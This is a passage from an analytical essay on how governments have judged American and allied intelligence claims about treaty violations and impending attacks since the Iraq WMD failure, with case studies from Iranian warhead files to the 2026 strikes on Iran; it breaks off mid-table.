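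A sincere doubter should be able to point to something the new case shares with the old one, such as reliance on a single informant or an inference from gaps in the records, and to say what would change their mind. Igor Ivanov met the second test in March 2003 when he demanded that international inspectors assess any American find. He may also have hoped to embarrass Washington, but he named a condition that the Bush administration could have met.

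A government that sincerely distrusts American intelligence because of Iraq should distrust it equally when the accused is a rival. If it cites Iraq only to defend its friends, it is probably using the precedent for convenience. Doubt is more convincing when a government risks something by expressing it, as when an ally that depends on American protection refuses to endorse a charge.

An accused state's own references to Iraq are very weak evidence of whether it is complying, because a guilty government is about as likely to mention the case as an innocent one. Other governments can learn more from how the state treats inspectors, though this can also mislead them. Iraq obstructed inspections in 1997 and 1998, years after it had destroyed the weapons the inspectors were looking for.

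## Accusations of breaking arms treaties after 2003

Since 2003, governments have had to judge several new accusations that a state had broken an arms treaty. The United States made or supported six well-known ones: two against Iran, two against Syria, and one each against Russia and China. The intelligence failure in Iraq made American officials more careful in some of these cases, and accused governments sometimes cited it in reply.

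### Documents on Iranian warhead work

Iran had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never to make nuclear weapons. In July 2005 American officials met the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, in Vienna and showed him excerpts from more than 1,000 pages of Iranian files that seemed to describe work on a warhead. William Broad and David Sanger reported the meeting in The New York Times that November. The files covered tests of high explosives, a small-scale process for converting uranium, and changes to the nose cone of the Shahab-3 missile so it could carry a new payload. The Americans said the files came from a laptop that a contact in Iran had supplied in 2004, and they refused to say much more about it.

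Britain, France and Germany had already seen the files and took them seriously. Other governments were harder to persuade, partly because of Iraq. Iran called the files forgeries, which was possible, since anyone with enough technical knowledge could have typed them. The IAEA had exposed the forged Niger papers only two years earlier. In February 2007 the Los Angeles Times reported complaints from diplomats in Vienna that most American tips about Iran had not helped inspectors find anything.

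The IAEA also had trouble questioning Iran about the files. It told its board in 2008 that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no permission to give Iran copies. Iranian officials could therefore view the documents but had to respond without copies.

Meanwhile, American intelligence agencies changed their minds about whether Iran was still working on nuclear weapons. In May 2005 they had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop them. In December 2007 they published the main conclusions of a new National Intelligence Estimate, in which they judged, again with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons work in the autumn of 2003. President Bush was pressing for tougher sanctions, so the finding was inconvenient for him and therefore more believable to others.

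By November 2011 the IAEA had information from more than ten countries and from its own inquiries, and it judged this information credible as a whole. In its final assessment in December 2015, after Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme, the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and that some work had continued afterwards. It found that the effort had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills, and it had no credible sign of any such work after 2009.

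The accusation was therefore right about what Iran had done, but the main effort had ended before American officials showed anyone the files. The IAEA also found that the uranium conversion process in one of the papers was technically flawed and worse than the one Iran already had in its declared programme. Sceptics had seen this as a sign of forgery, but the flaws could also have come from a weapons team kept apart from the civilian programme.

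Getting this answer took ten years. Files that Israeli agents removed from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 later added much detail about the same programme.

### The Fordow enrichment plant

On 25 September 2009, at a summit in Pittsburgh, President Barack Obama, the British prime minister Gordon Brown and the French president Nicolas Sarkozy together accused Iran of building a secret uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. American officials said they had watched the site for years. The three governments had given the IAEA their evidence the day before.

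Iran had told the IAEA in a letter on 21 September that it was building a second enrichment plant. Western officials believed Iran disclosed the site because it had learned that they knew about it. After the letter, neither side disputed that the plant existed, which removed most of the usual argument and left comparisons with Iraq with little force.

Inspectors visited in late October and found a plant that matched Iran's description. It was at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none installed. ElBaradei told The New York Times that the inspectors had found nothing to worry about.

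Iran and its accusers still disagreed about when it should have declared the plant. In 2003 Iran had accepted a rule requiring it to report a new facility as soon as it decided to build one. In 2007 it announced that it was returning to an older rule, under which it did not have to report a facility until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA said Iran could not change the rule on its own. Iran also said the project began in the second half of 2007, but the agency had information suggesting that design work began in 2006, when the stricter rule undoubtedly applied.

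The plant's purpose had to be inferred. Obama said that its size and layout did not fit a peaceful programme. Three thousand centrifuges were too few to fuel a power station but could enrich enough uranium for about one bomb a year. Iran answered that it wanted a backup in case somebody bombed its main plant at Natanz. That reason isn't absurd, since American aircraft bombed both plants in June 2025, but it doesn't explain why Iran kept the site secret.

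In November 2009 the IAEA's board voted 25 to 3 to tell Iran to stop construction. Russia and China, which had both opposed the United States over Iraq, voted in favour. The joint announcement may have helped, but Iran's admission and the inspectors' visit probably mattered more.

### Syria's bombed reactor

In April 2007, Israel showed the White House photographs taken inside a large, isolated building in eastern Syria. They appeared to show a nuclear reactor under construction, similar to the one North Korea had used to make plutonium at Yongbyon. Syria had declared no such reactor to the IAEA. Israel asked the United States to bomb the building.

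CIA director Michael Hayden told Bush that the agency had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but only low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme, because it could not find a plant for separating plutonium or any work on a warhead. Many people thought a weapon was the only sensible purpose for such a reactor, but the CIA would not report that inference as if it had evidence for each step. In Iraq, its analysts had treated their inference from the tanker trucks almost as if it were evidence.

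Bush wrote in his 2010 memoir that he told the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. Vice President Dick Cheney argued for an American strike. Cheney recalled in his memoir that when Bush asked whether anyone agreed with the vice president, nobody raised a hand. He attributed his colleagues' caution partly to the bad intelligence on Iraq. The colleagues also had other reasons, including a war in Iraq that was going badly and the risk of starting another.

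Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. The United States kept quiet until 24 April 2008, when officials showed Congress and reporters a video with the photographs of the interior. ElBaradei criticised Israel for bombing the site before anyone could inspect it, and the United States for not telling his agency sooner. Syrian officials denied that the building was a reactor and compared the charge to the false claims about Iraq.

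The delay made the charge much harder to check. Syria had cleared the rubble and put up a new building within weeks of the attack. When IAEA inspectors came in June 2008, they could only take samples from the surroundings, and these contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. Syria refused to let the inspectors return or visit three other sites that might have been connected.

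In May 2011, almost four years after the bombing, the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month its board found Syria in breach of its duties by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Security Council never acted.

The care American agencies took in describing the reactor suggests that they had learned something from Iraq. But they also had much better evidence this time, since no analyst in 2002 had photographs from inside an Iraqi weapons plant. It is impossible to tell how the agencies would have described the reactor if the Iraq failure had not happened.

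### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and Russia from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014, the State Department publicly accused Russia of testing such a missile. American officials had raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and briefed NATO allies in early 2014. They did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017.

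Inspectors could not check the charge because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. Russia denied it and complained that the United States had shown no proof. American officials answered that they had privately given Russia enough information to identify the missile, including its test history, but outsiders could not judge either side's statement.

The director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, explained part of the evidence on 30 November 2018. The treaty allowed Russia to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. According to Coats, Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test alone could have looked legal, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

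NATO hardened its position in stages. In December 2017 the allies said that a Russian missile system raised serious concerns. In July 2018 they said a violation was the most plausible explanation, since Russia had given no credible answer. On 4 December 2018 their foreign ministers concluded that Russia had developed and fielded a missile that broke the treaty. A week earlier, the Dutch government had told its parliament that its own information confirmed the violation, which gave other countries a reason to believe the charge even if they distrusted Washington.

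The allies had diplomatic reasons to endorse the accusation, apart from the evidence. President Donald Trump had announced in October that the United States would leave the treaty, and European governments wanted to delay the withdrawal and keep the alliance together. On the day of NATO's statement, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply. The Dutch claim and the gradual change in wording suggest that the evidence also influenced the allies.

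In January 2019, near Moscow, Russia displayed what it said were the missile's canister and launcher, and gave the range as 480 kilometres. The United States and its main allies did not attend. Visitors could not have determined the range from the outside of a canister, so the display could not have resolved much of the dispute.

Stronger evidence emerged after the INF Treaty had ended. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Russia had been firing 9M729 missiles at Ukraine and that, according to a Ukrainian military source, one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reason to publicise such a finding, but it also had debris from the missiles.

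### Syria's chemical weapons declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after the sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The treaty required it to declare its whole chemical arsenal to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance. Syria disclosed 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics. The last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, and the OPCW later confirmed that contractors and governments abroad had destroyed them all.

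These results covered only what Syria had declared. Inspectors can destroy every item on a list without learning whether the list is complete, so the results did not confirm that Syria had disarmed. In a 2017 statement published by the OPCW, one delegation suggested that they did, quoting a report that Syria had eliminated "all declared chemical weapons material and equipment".

The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to check Syria's list. In October of that year, Sigrid Kaag, who led the joint UN-OPCW mission, told the Security Council that Syria had disclosed four more facilities, including one for making the poison ricin. Global Issues' *UN disarmament chief urges Syria to come clean on chemical weapons* (2022) reports that Syria had submitted 17 amendments by January 2022. Each correction proved that the previous version had been incomplete, as Iraq's corrections had in the 1990s.

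#### Why inspectors doubted it

Some of the OPCW's doubts came from gaps in records, as in Iraq, but it also had physical evidence against Syria's account. Its director-general, Fernando Arias, gave the Security Council an example in December 2020 (reported in the United Nations' *Syria's Chemical Weapons Declaration Cannot Be Considered Accurate, Complete*). Syria had declared a production plant but said it had never used it. Samples and other material collected since 2014 indicated that the plant had produced nerve agents or loaded them into weapons. The OPCW asked Syria to declare the agents and their quantities.

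Inspectors also found an unexplained chemical at the Barzah research centre in November 2018. A UN text reposted by SSPC describes it as a Schedule 2 chemical. Schedule 2 is a treaty list of substances that can help make weapons but also have some civilian uses.

The use of sarin was stronger evidence. In April 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. To use sarin in 2017, Syria must have either kept some back in 2014 or made more later, and in either case it had not declared everything it had.

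Arias said that 19 issues remained open. According to the Daily Journal's account of his remarks, Barbara Woodward, then Britain's UN ambassador, later told the Council that these issues concerned the fate of several hundred tons of chemical agents, thousands of munitions or both. The OPCW wrote of "potentially undeclared and/or unverified" agents and munitions, but did not claim that Syria still held these amounts. Its wording was closer to Hans Blix's on Iraq than to Colin Powell's.

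#### How Syria and Russia answered

Syria's representative told the December 2020 meeting that the accusations added to the lies the United States had used to justify invasions "from Viet Nam to Iraq to Libya". In another speech, Syria's mission to the UN praised Blix and the former UNSCOM inspector Scott Ritter for resisting American and British pressure over Iraq.

Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector in Iraq before the war, was a poor example to cite in Syria's defense. He had refused to conclude that Iraq's missing items existed, but he had also told the Security Council that Iraq's declaration left old questions unanswered. Fernando Arias, the head of the OPCW, was saying much the same about Syria's declaration. The Iraq failure was also less relevant to an accusation by international inspectors who had their own samples than to one that depended on the defector known as Curveball.

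Russia argued that the OPCW was deliberately keeping the case open. Its representative cited a former OPCW team leader who said that many countries had problems with their first declarations but none had faced such criticism. He also complained that the organisation pressed Syria over tiny amounts of chemicals while ignoring 200 tons missing in Libya. If true, this would show unequal treatment, but it would not make Syria's declaration complete. Britain pointed out that the OPCW and Syria had just closed three issues, so Syria could evidently resolve such issues when it provided answers.

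In July 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons used at Ltamenah and any others it still held. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend several of Syria's rights under the treaty.

#### What inspectors found after the government fell

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. They have been visiting sites since March 2025. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and that the OPCW had information about more than 100 others. By May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 of these, interviewed former weapons experts and collected dozens of boxes of documents.

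At one undeclared site in Syria, inspectors found decaying barrels in the ground, and laboratories detected two chemical warfare agents in samples from them. In an April statement, the OPCW said that what it had learned supported its earlier conclusion that Assad's government had withheld information about the extent of its chemical weapons programme (OPCW, 2026). Fighting in the region had forced the inspectors to leave Syria on 17 March, but they soon returned.

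In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites along the northern coast and in central Syria, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Britain called the discovery "further proof of Assad's attempt to actively deceive the international community". France thought inspectors were only beginning to learn how much Assad had hidden.

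The new government amended the declaration in June. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in September that the amendment added a production plant, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July. In August inspectors confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions they had seen it destroy since 2014.

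Russia welcomed the restoration of Syria's rights but still doubted that the weapons were Assad's. Its representative said in September that armed groups had controlled much of the country during the war and that Islamic State had made and used chemical weapons. This is a fair reason not to blame the old government for every barrel inspectors find, but it is much less convincing for the bombs, because a group without aircraft would have little use for them. The United States said the bombs were similar to the type used at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Inspectors can also use documents and interviews with people who worked in the programme to establish who owned the weapons, though the new government has its own reasons to blame its predecessor.

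#### What is still missing

The discoveries proved that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but not that Assad kept several hundred tons of chemical agent. The munitions destroyed in August were in a treaty category that ThePrint describes as unfilled munitions and other equipment for releasing chemical weapons. Inspectors have found traces of agent in the barrels and an undeclared ingredient for nerve agents, but they have not reported a stock close to the size of the gap in the accounts. Most of that agent is still unaccounted for. Experts quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) warned that more weapons might be buried or easy to steal.

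All 19 issues were still open in September 2026, although the government was now cooperating. Foreign minister Asaad al-Shaibani said in October that Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents (Xinhua, 2026). But the former government had hidden or destroyed other records, and mines and damaged buildings made some sites hard to search. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today that he did not believe Syria would ever have "a 100-percent accurate declaration" (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

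New gaps can also appear while inspectors are closing old ones. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported the site to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. If nobody finds them, this gap will have arisen under a government that had no part in the original programme and no obvious wish to hide it.

The search continued in late November. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reported for Syrian state media that inspectors had identified more suspected chemical weapons equipment that month. The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said she and the Syrian government had agreed to work faster.

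Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014, but they found the bombs only twelve years later, after a change of government. If Assad had stayed in power, the OPCW would probably still be reporting gaps, and Russia would still be calling them artificial.

### The alleged Chinese nuclear test

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said China was preparing tests with yields "in the hundreds of tonnes" of explosive, according to AFP's *US accuses China of secret nuclear explosive tests* (2026). The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had a yield of about 15,000 tonnes.

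DiNanno said China had hidden the explosion by "decoupling", which means setting it off inside a large underground cavity so that less energy passes into the surrounding rock. In ideal conditions this can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. A 300-tonne test would then look like an ordinary explosion of about 4 tonnes.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear tests. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time and later analysis had not changed this. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, denied the charge and cited Floyd's statement, calling it a clarification (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026)).

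Floyd's statement did not clear China, however. The network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes or more, and the United States alleged a smaller test or one whose signal China had muffled. The sensors would probably have missed such a test, so their failure to identify one is only weak evidence that none took place.

Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the American government released more intelligence on 17 February, including a signal recorded by a remote station in Kazakhstan. Floyd then said in CTBTO (2026) that the network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test, both far too small for it to identify as nuclear tests. The coordinates he gave are about 60 kilometres apart, though location estimates for such weak signals are imprecise. The events are consistent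 with the accusation, but small earthquakes or ordinary blasting could also cause weak signals.

*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington institute, reports no indication of a test at China's old testing ground on the date in question. This too counts only slightly against the charge, because a covert underground test might leave little visible in satellite images.

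The accusation also suited American policy. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and a charge of secret Chinese tests supported that plan. The charge could still be true. Some independent experts had already suspected Chinese testing, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM. But no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge by 17 February.

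If the treaty were in force, a member could request an on-site inspection to settle such a dispute, and 30 of the 51 members of the executive council would have to agree. The treaty cannot enter into force until several more countries ratify it, including the United States and China, so nobody can demand an inspection. Outsiders have only faint seismic signals to examine and must rely on how much they trust each government. The memory of Iraq can do the most damage to an American accusation in this situation.

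### Comparing the six cases

| Case | Who first saw the evidence | Who checked it | Part played by Iraq | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian warhead documents | IAEA leaders and close allies | IAEA | Made some governments doubt the files | Largely confirmed for work before 2004, after ten years |
| Fordow plant | IAEA, then the public | IAEA | Little, since Iran admitted the plant existed | Existence confirmed within weeks; purpose disputed |
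| Syrian reactor | US government, from Israel | IAEA, after the bombing | Made Washington more cautious; Syria used it in reply | "Very likely" a reactor, after almost four years |
| Russian 9M729 missile | Allies and Russia, in private | Allied intelligence services | Not central to Russia's defence | NATO agreed after more than four years |
| Syrian chemical declaration | OPCW members and the Security Council | OPCW | Syria cited it against its critics | Proved incomplete after twelve years; amounts still unknown |
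| Alleged Chinese test | A disarmament conference, with few details | CTBTO and outside researchers | China relied mainly on the CTBTO's statement | Unconfirmed as of February 2026 |

In the five cases with an answer, the main charge was right or very probably right. Five cases are too few to show that American accusations have become reliable since Iraq, even if they were a random sample. If 45 percent of all such accusations were false, five chosen at random would still all be true about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

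These disputes are not a random sample, because people remember the ones that led to something and true accusations are easier to settle. Inspectors can prove an accusation by finding a hidden bomb, but if there is no bomb, they can search for years without proving that. Some of the unresolved accusations may therefore be false, and officials may have dropped other false ones before anyone heard of them.

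Choosing different cases would give a different impression. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In 2007 an American official told the Senate that the agencies had only moderate confidence that the programme existed. This looked like another embarrassing retreat, and in a list of cases ending in 2009 the accusation would have counted against the United States. But in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges.

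The record would also look different if it included other accusers. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia. Three members voted against and ten abstained.

The cases are also poor evidence of how the Iraq failure affected later accusations, because nobody can observe the same disputes without it. Russia would probably have denied the missile charge anyway, and governments often hesitate to rely on secret evidence when it points to a decision with serious consequences. The accusation about Fordow persuaded more governments than the one about the Syrian reactor, but the two cases differ in several ways. Iran admitted the plant existed and inspectors could visit it, while Israel had bombed the reactor and Syria had cleared away what was left.

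A count of true and false accusations is also not enough to calculate the accuser's false-alarm rate, because governments seldom publish suspicions they decided not to voice.

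## Intelligence claims about war and attack after 2003

Governments also use secret intelligence to argue for a military strike, or to warn that another state is about to start a war. Listeners can believe such a claim and still oppose what the speaker wants to do about it, as they could in the Security Council in 2003.

### The Ghouta attack and the British vote

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit several rebel-held districts of Ghouta and killed hundreds of people. Within days the United States, Britain and France were preparing to bomb Syrian military targets in response.

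On 29 August the British government published a letter from Jon Day, chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's joint intelligence assessments. Day wrote that the attack had killed at least 350 people and that the Syrian government was "highly likely" to be responsible. He relied partly on videos and other open evidence, and partly on the lack of any credible sign that the rebels had chemical weapons. He also admitted that the committee saw no obvious reason for Assad to use them on that scale while UN inspectors were in Damascus. Tony Blair had acknowledged much less doubt in his foreword to the 2002 dossier on Iraq, where he wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

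The White House published its own assessment the next day. It expressed "high confidence" that the Syrian government was responsible, and cited intercepted messages and signs that chemical weapons staff had been preparing for three days. It put the dead at 1,429, about four times the British minimum. Secretary of State John Kerry said the agencies had reviewed the evidence "more than mindful of the Iraq experience". According to Jeffrey Goldberg's 2016 article in The Atlantic, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told President Obama that the case was strong but not a "slam dunk", the phrase George Tenet had used about Iraq's weapons.

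Prime Minister David Cameron told the House of Commons on 29 August that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. He argued that Syria was different because nobody was searching for hidden weapons or planning an invasion. He conceded that nobody could be completely certain who had carried out the attack, and asked MPs to make a judgment. Ed Miliband, the leader of the opposition Labour Party, argued that Iraq had shown that evidence should come before a decision. He wanted to wait for the UN inspectors' report and a Security Council vote.

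Cameron had already rewritten his motion to meet much of this objection, promising to wait for the inspectors and to hold a second vote before any British strike. MPs rejected Labour's amendment by 332 votes to 220, and then the government's motion by 285 to 272. Most MPs had therefore voted for one of two texts that left military action open. Cameron nevertheless said that Parliament did not want military action and that he would respect its view.

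Few MPs disputed that a chemical attack had taken place. Some doubted that Assad had ordered it, but many were more worried about whether a strike would be legal, what it would achieve and how Britain would stay out of a longer war. In the United States, too, more people accepted the evidence than supported a strike. In a Pew Research Center poll taken that weekend, 53 percent of adults thought there was clear evidence that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons, but only 29 percent favoured air strikes.

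Iraq probably did change the outcome in Britain. The motion would have passed by 279 to 278 if seven MPs had switched sides, and 30 Conservatives and nine Liberal Democrats from the governing parties voted against it. Seven of them could plausibly have done so because of Iraq. But the government also hurried the debate and managed its own MPs badly, and two ministers missed the vote because they did not hear the bell. Iraq seems to have weakened MPs' trust in a prime minister's timetable more than their belief in the intelligence.

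The UN team, led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, reported on 16 September. It found "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had carried sarin into Ghouta, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said that 85 percent of the blood samples had tested positive. The report Miliband wanted to wait for therefore established that chemical weapons had been used, which MPs had hardly disputed. It did not address who fired the rockets, which some MPs had disputed, because the team had no mandate to do so.

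Later evidence supported the British and American conclusion. A UN commission of inquiry reported in 2014 that the attackers probably had access to the Syrian army's chemical stockpile. Reuters reported in 2018 that laboratories had found the same chemical markers in samples from Ghouta and in the stockpile Syria had handed over. In 2026, inspectors found undeclared rockets of the type used in the attack.

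The White House's claim about the launch point was weaker. Two American weapons analysts, Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol, calculated in January 2014 that the larger rockets could fly only about two kilometres, which would have been too short to reach the targets from the centre of the government-held area on the White House's map. Other researchers replied that government forces also held ground within two kilometres of the targets. The White House could have been wrong about the launch point but right about who was responsible, though critics of the accusation cited the range for years.

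The British vote also affected Washington, where Obama said two days later that he would ask Congress for approval. Many members seemed likely to refuse, but Congress never held a full vote because Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. France, which had led the opposition to war in 2003, published its own intelligence and was ready to join strikes on Syria. Its position suggests that a government could be sceptical about Iraq and still accept a better-supported charge, though France also had a different president by then.

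In April 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May joined American and French strikes on Syria after another alleged chemical attack, without first seeking Parliament's approval.

### The warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021, American and British intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine. The Biden administration decided to publish much more of its intelligence than governments usually do. In early December, officials gave The Washington Post an unclassified document with satellite photographs that indicated Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January 2022, they said Russia had placed saboteurs in eastern Ukraine to stage an attack on its own proxies, and Britain named a Ukrainian politician whom it said Moscow was considering as a puppet leader. On 3 February, the State Department said Russia planned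 to film a fake Ukrainian attack with actors and corpses.

Reporters asked for evidence of the film. Matt Lee of the Associated Press told the State Department's spokesman that a government statement was not evidence, and that he remembered "WMDs in Iraq" and official assurances that Kabul would not fall. The spokesman answered that officials had to protect their sources. Outsiders cannot check a conclusion published without its evidence, and in that respect the disclosures were not much better than Powell's.

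Other parts of the warning were easy to check. Commercial satellites photographed the Russian camps, and people filmed trains carrying tanks towards the border. France, Germany and Ukraine accepted that the troops were there but doubted that President Vladimir Putin would order a full invasion.

Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to be "monstrous" and had thought Russia had other options. French intelligence was right about the cost but wrongly inferred that it would deter Putin. German intelligence was so unprepared that Bruno Kahl, the head of its foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

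Iraq contributed to these doubts. François Heisbourg, a French security expert and longtime government adviser, told The Washington Post in August 2022 that French officials did not consider American intelligence "naturally reliable" and thought it prone to political manipulation. But Poland and the Baltic states, which had sent troops to Iraq on the basis of the false claims about Iraqi weapons, took the warning about Ukraine seriously. They already expected the worst from Russia, and that seems to have mattered more than the American record on Iraq.

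President Volodymyr Zelensky had practical reasons to play down the warnings. On 28 January 2022 he complained to reporters that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. That August he told The Washington Post that repeating the warnings publicly would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month and led many people to flee. He had also asked what good the warnings were without more weapons. His public statements are therefore poor evidence of what he privately believed, though many Ukrainian officials seem to have expected a smaller attack in the east.

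Secretary of State Antony Blinken addressed the UN Security Council on 17 February 2022, in the chamber where Powell had spoken. He said the Russian invasion would begin with a pretext, such as a fake bombing or a staged chemical attack, followed by missile strikes, cyberattacks and an advance on targets that included Kyiv. He acknowledged that some people recalled "previous instances where intelligence ultimately did not bear out". He said this case was different because he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one", and because everyone could see the Russian build-up.

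The second reason was better than the first, because visible troops were independent evidence, while a speaker who wants to prevent a war can still be mistaken. Blinken also said that he would gladly accept criticism if Russia did not invade. That commitment was useful, but it would not have been a fair test of the warning. If Putin had cancelled the attack because the United States had exposed it, the warning would have looked like a false alarm even though the intelligence was right. Accusations about hidden weapons avoid this problem because whether the weapons exist is already settled when the accusation is made.

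Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Americans had correctly predicted the invasion and the advance on Kyiv, but they underestimated Ukraine's resistance. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, had reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours.

The Iraq failure changed how Washington presented its intelligence on Russia's plan to invade Ukraine more clearly than it changed what other governments did. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight, and the United States was asking mainly for sanctions and weapons, so allies could accept the warning without agreeing to a war. European governments helped prepare sanctions while they still doubted the forecast, and imposed them quickly after the invasion. Disbelief in the warning probably did more to hinder other preparations than to delay sanctions, especially in Ukraine, but Zelensky's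 reasons for delay had little to do with Iraq.

Being right about Ukraine did restore some trust. Burkhard openly admitted that the Americans had been correct, and the head of French military intelligence left his post within weeks. *The Mission*, Tim Weiner's 2025 history of the CIA, presents the Ukraine warning as a success that helped the agency recover from Iraq. In February 2026 The Guardian published a reconstruction by Shaun Walker based on more than 100 interviews. It described how much American and British agencies had learned about Putin's plans and how widely European governments had dismissed this intelligence, for several reasons including Iraq.

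But an accurate forecast does not always overcome distrust. On 7 March 2024 the American embassy in Moscow warned that extremists might soon attack concerts there. Putin had ordered the invasion of Ukraine, so he knew that the American warning about it had been accurate, yet he dismissed this one as provocative and compared it to blackmail. Three days after he said so, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. His hostility to the United States evidently influenced him more than its recent accuracy.

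Allies also began to worry about what American leaders would do with intelligence. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more careful about what they shared with Washington, partly because they feared it would be politicised. Analysts' accurate work in 2022 could do little to ease that fear, because it concerned different people in a new administration.

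### The cases for striking Iran in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told Congress that the agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons.

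Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year, or perhaps a few months. On 17 June, when a reporter reminded President Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he answered, "I don't care what she said", and said Iran had been very close to having a weapon. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites five days later.

Part of the disagreement came from measuring different things. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House offers shifting rationales for war with Iran* reported that, before the strikes, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in "probably less than one week". It put the time needed to make the weapon itself at two to four months. CNN reported in June 2025 that Iran was up to three years from a weapon it could deliver to a target. An official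 could make Iran sound a week from the bomb by citing only the shortest figure. All three figures depended on Iran deciding to build a bomb, and the agencies did not think it had decided to.

Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the Iranian sites. The DIA's early assessment, which leaked within days, was that the strikes had delayed the programme by only a few months. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, responded that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the DIA's head, Jeffrey Kruse, that August. Officials cited a loss of confidence in him. Nobody has shown that he was dismissed because of the assessment, but an analyst could easily have concluded that he was.

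The United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Bush administration had spent months presenting intelligence before it invaded Iraq, whereas Trump made some claims about Iran in his State of the Union address on 24 February and gave his main case in a video of about eight minutes. Dunlop (2026) noted in *Questions cloud Trump's case for war against Iran* that he posted the video more than an hour after the American strikes began.

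The table sets some of the administration's statements beside other assessments from the same period.

| What officials said in February 2026 | Other assessments |
|---|---|
| Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme (Trump) | Work continued at some undamaged sites, but there was no sign of renewed enrichment |
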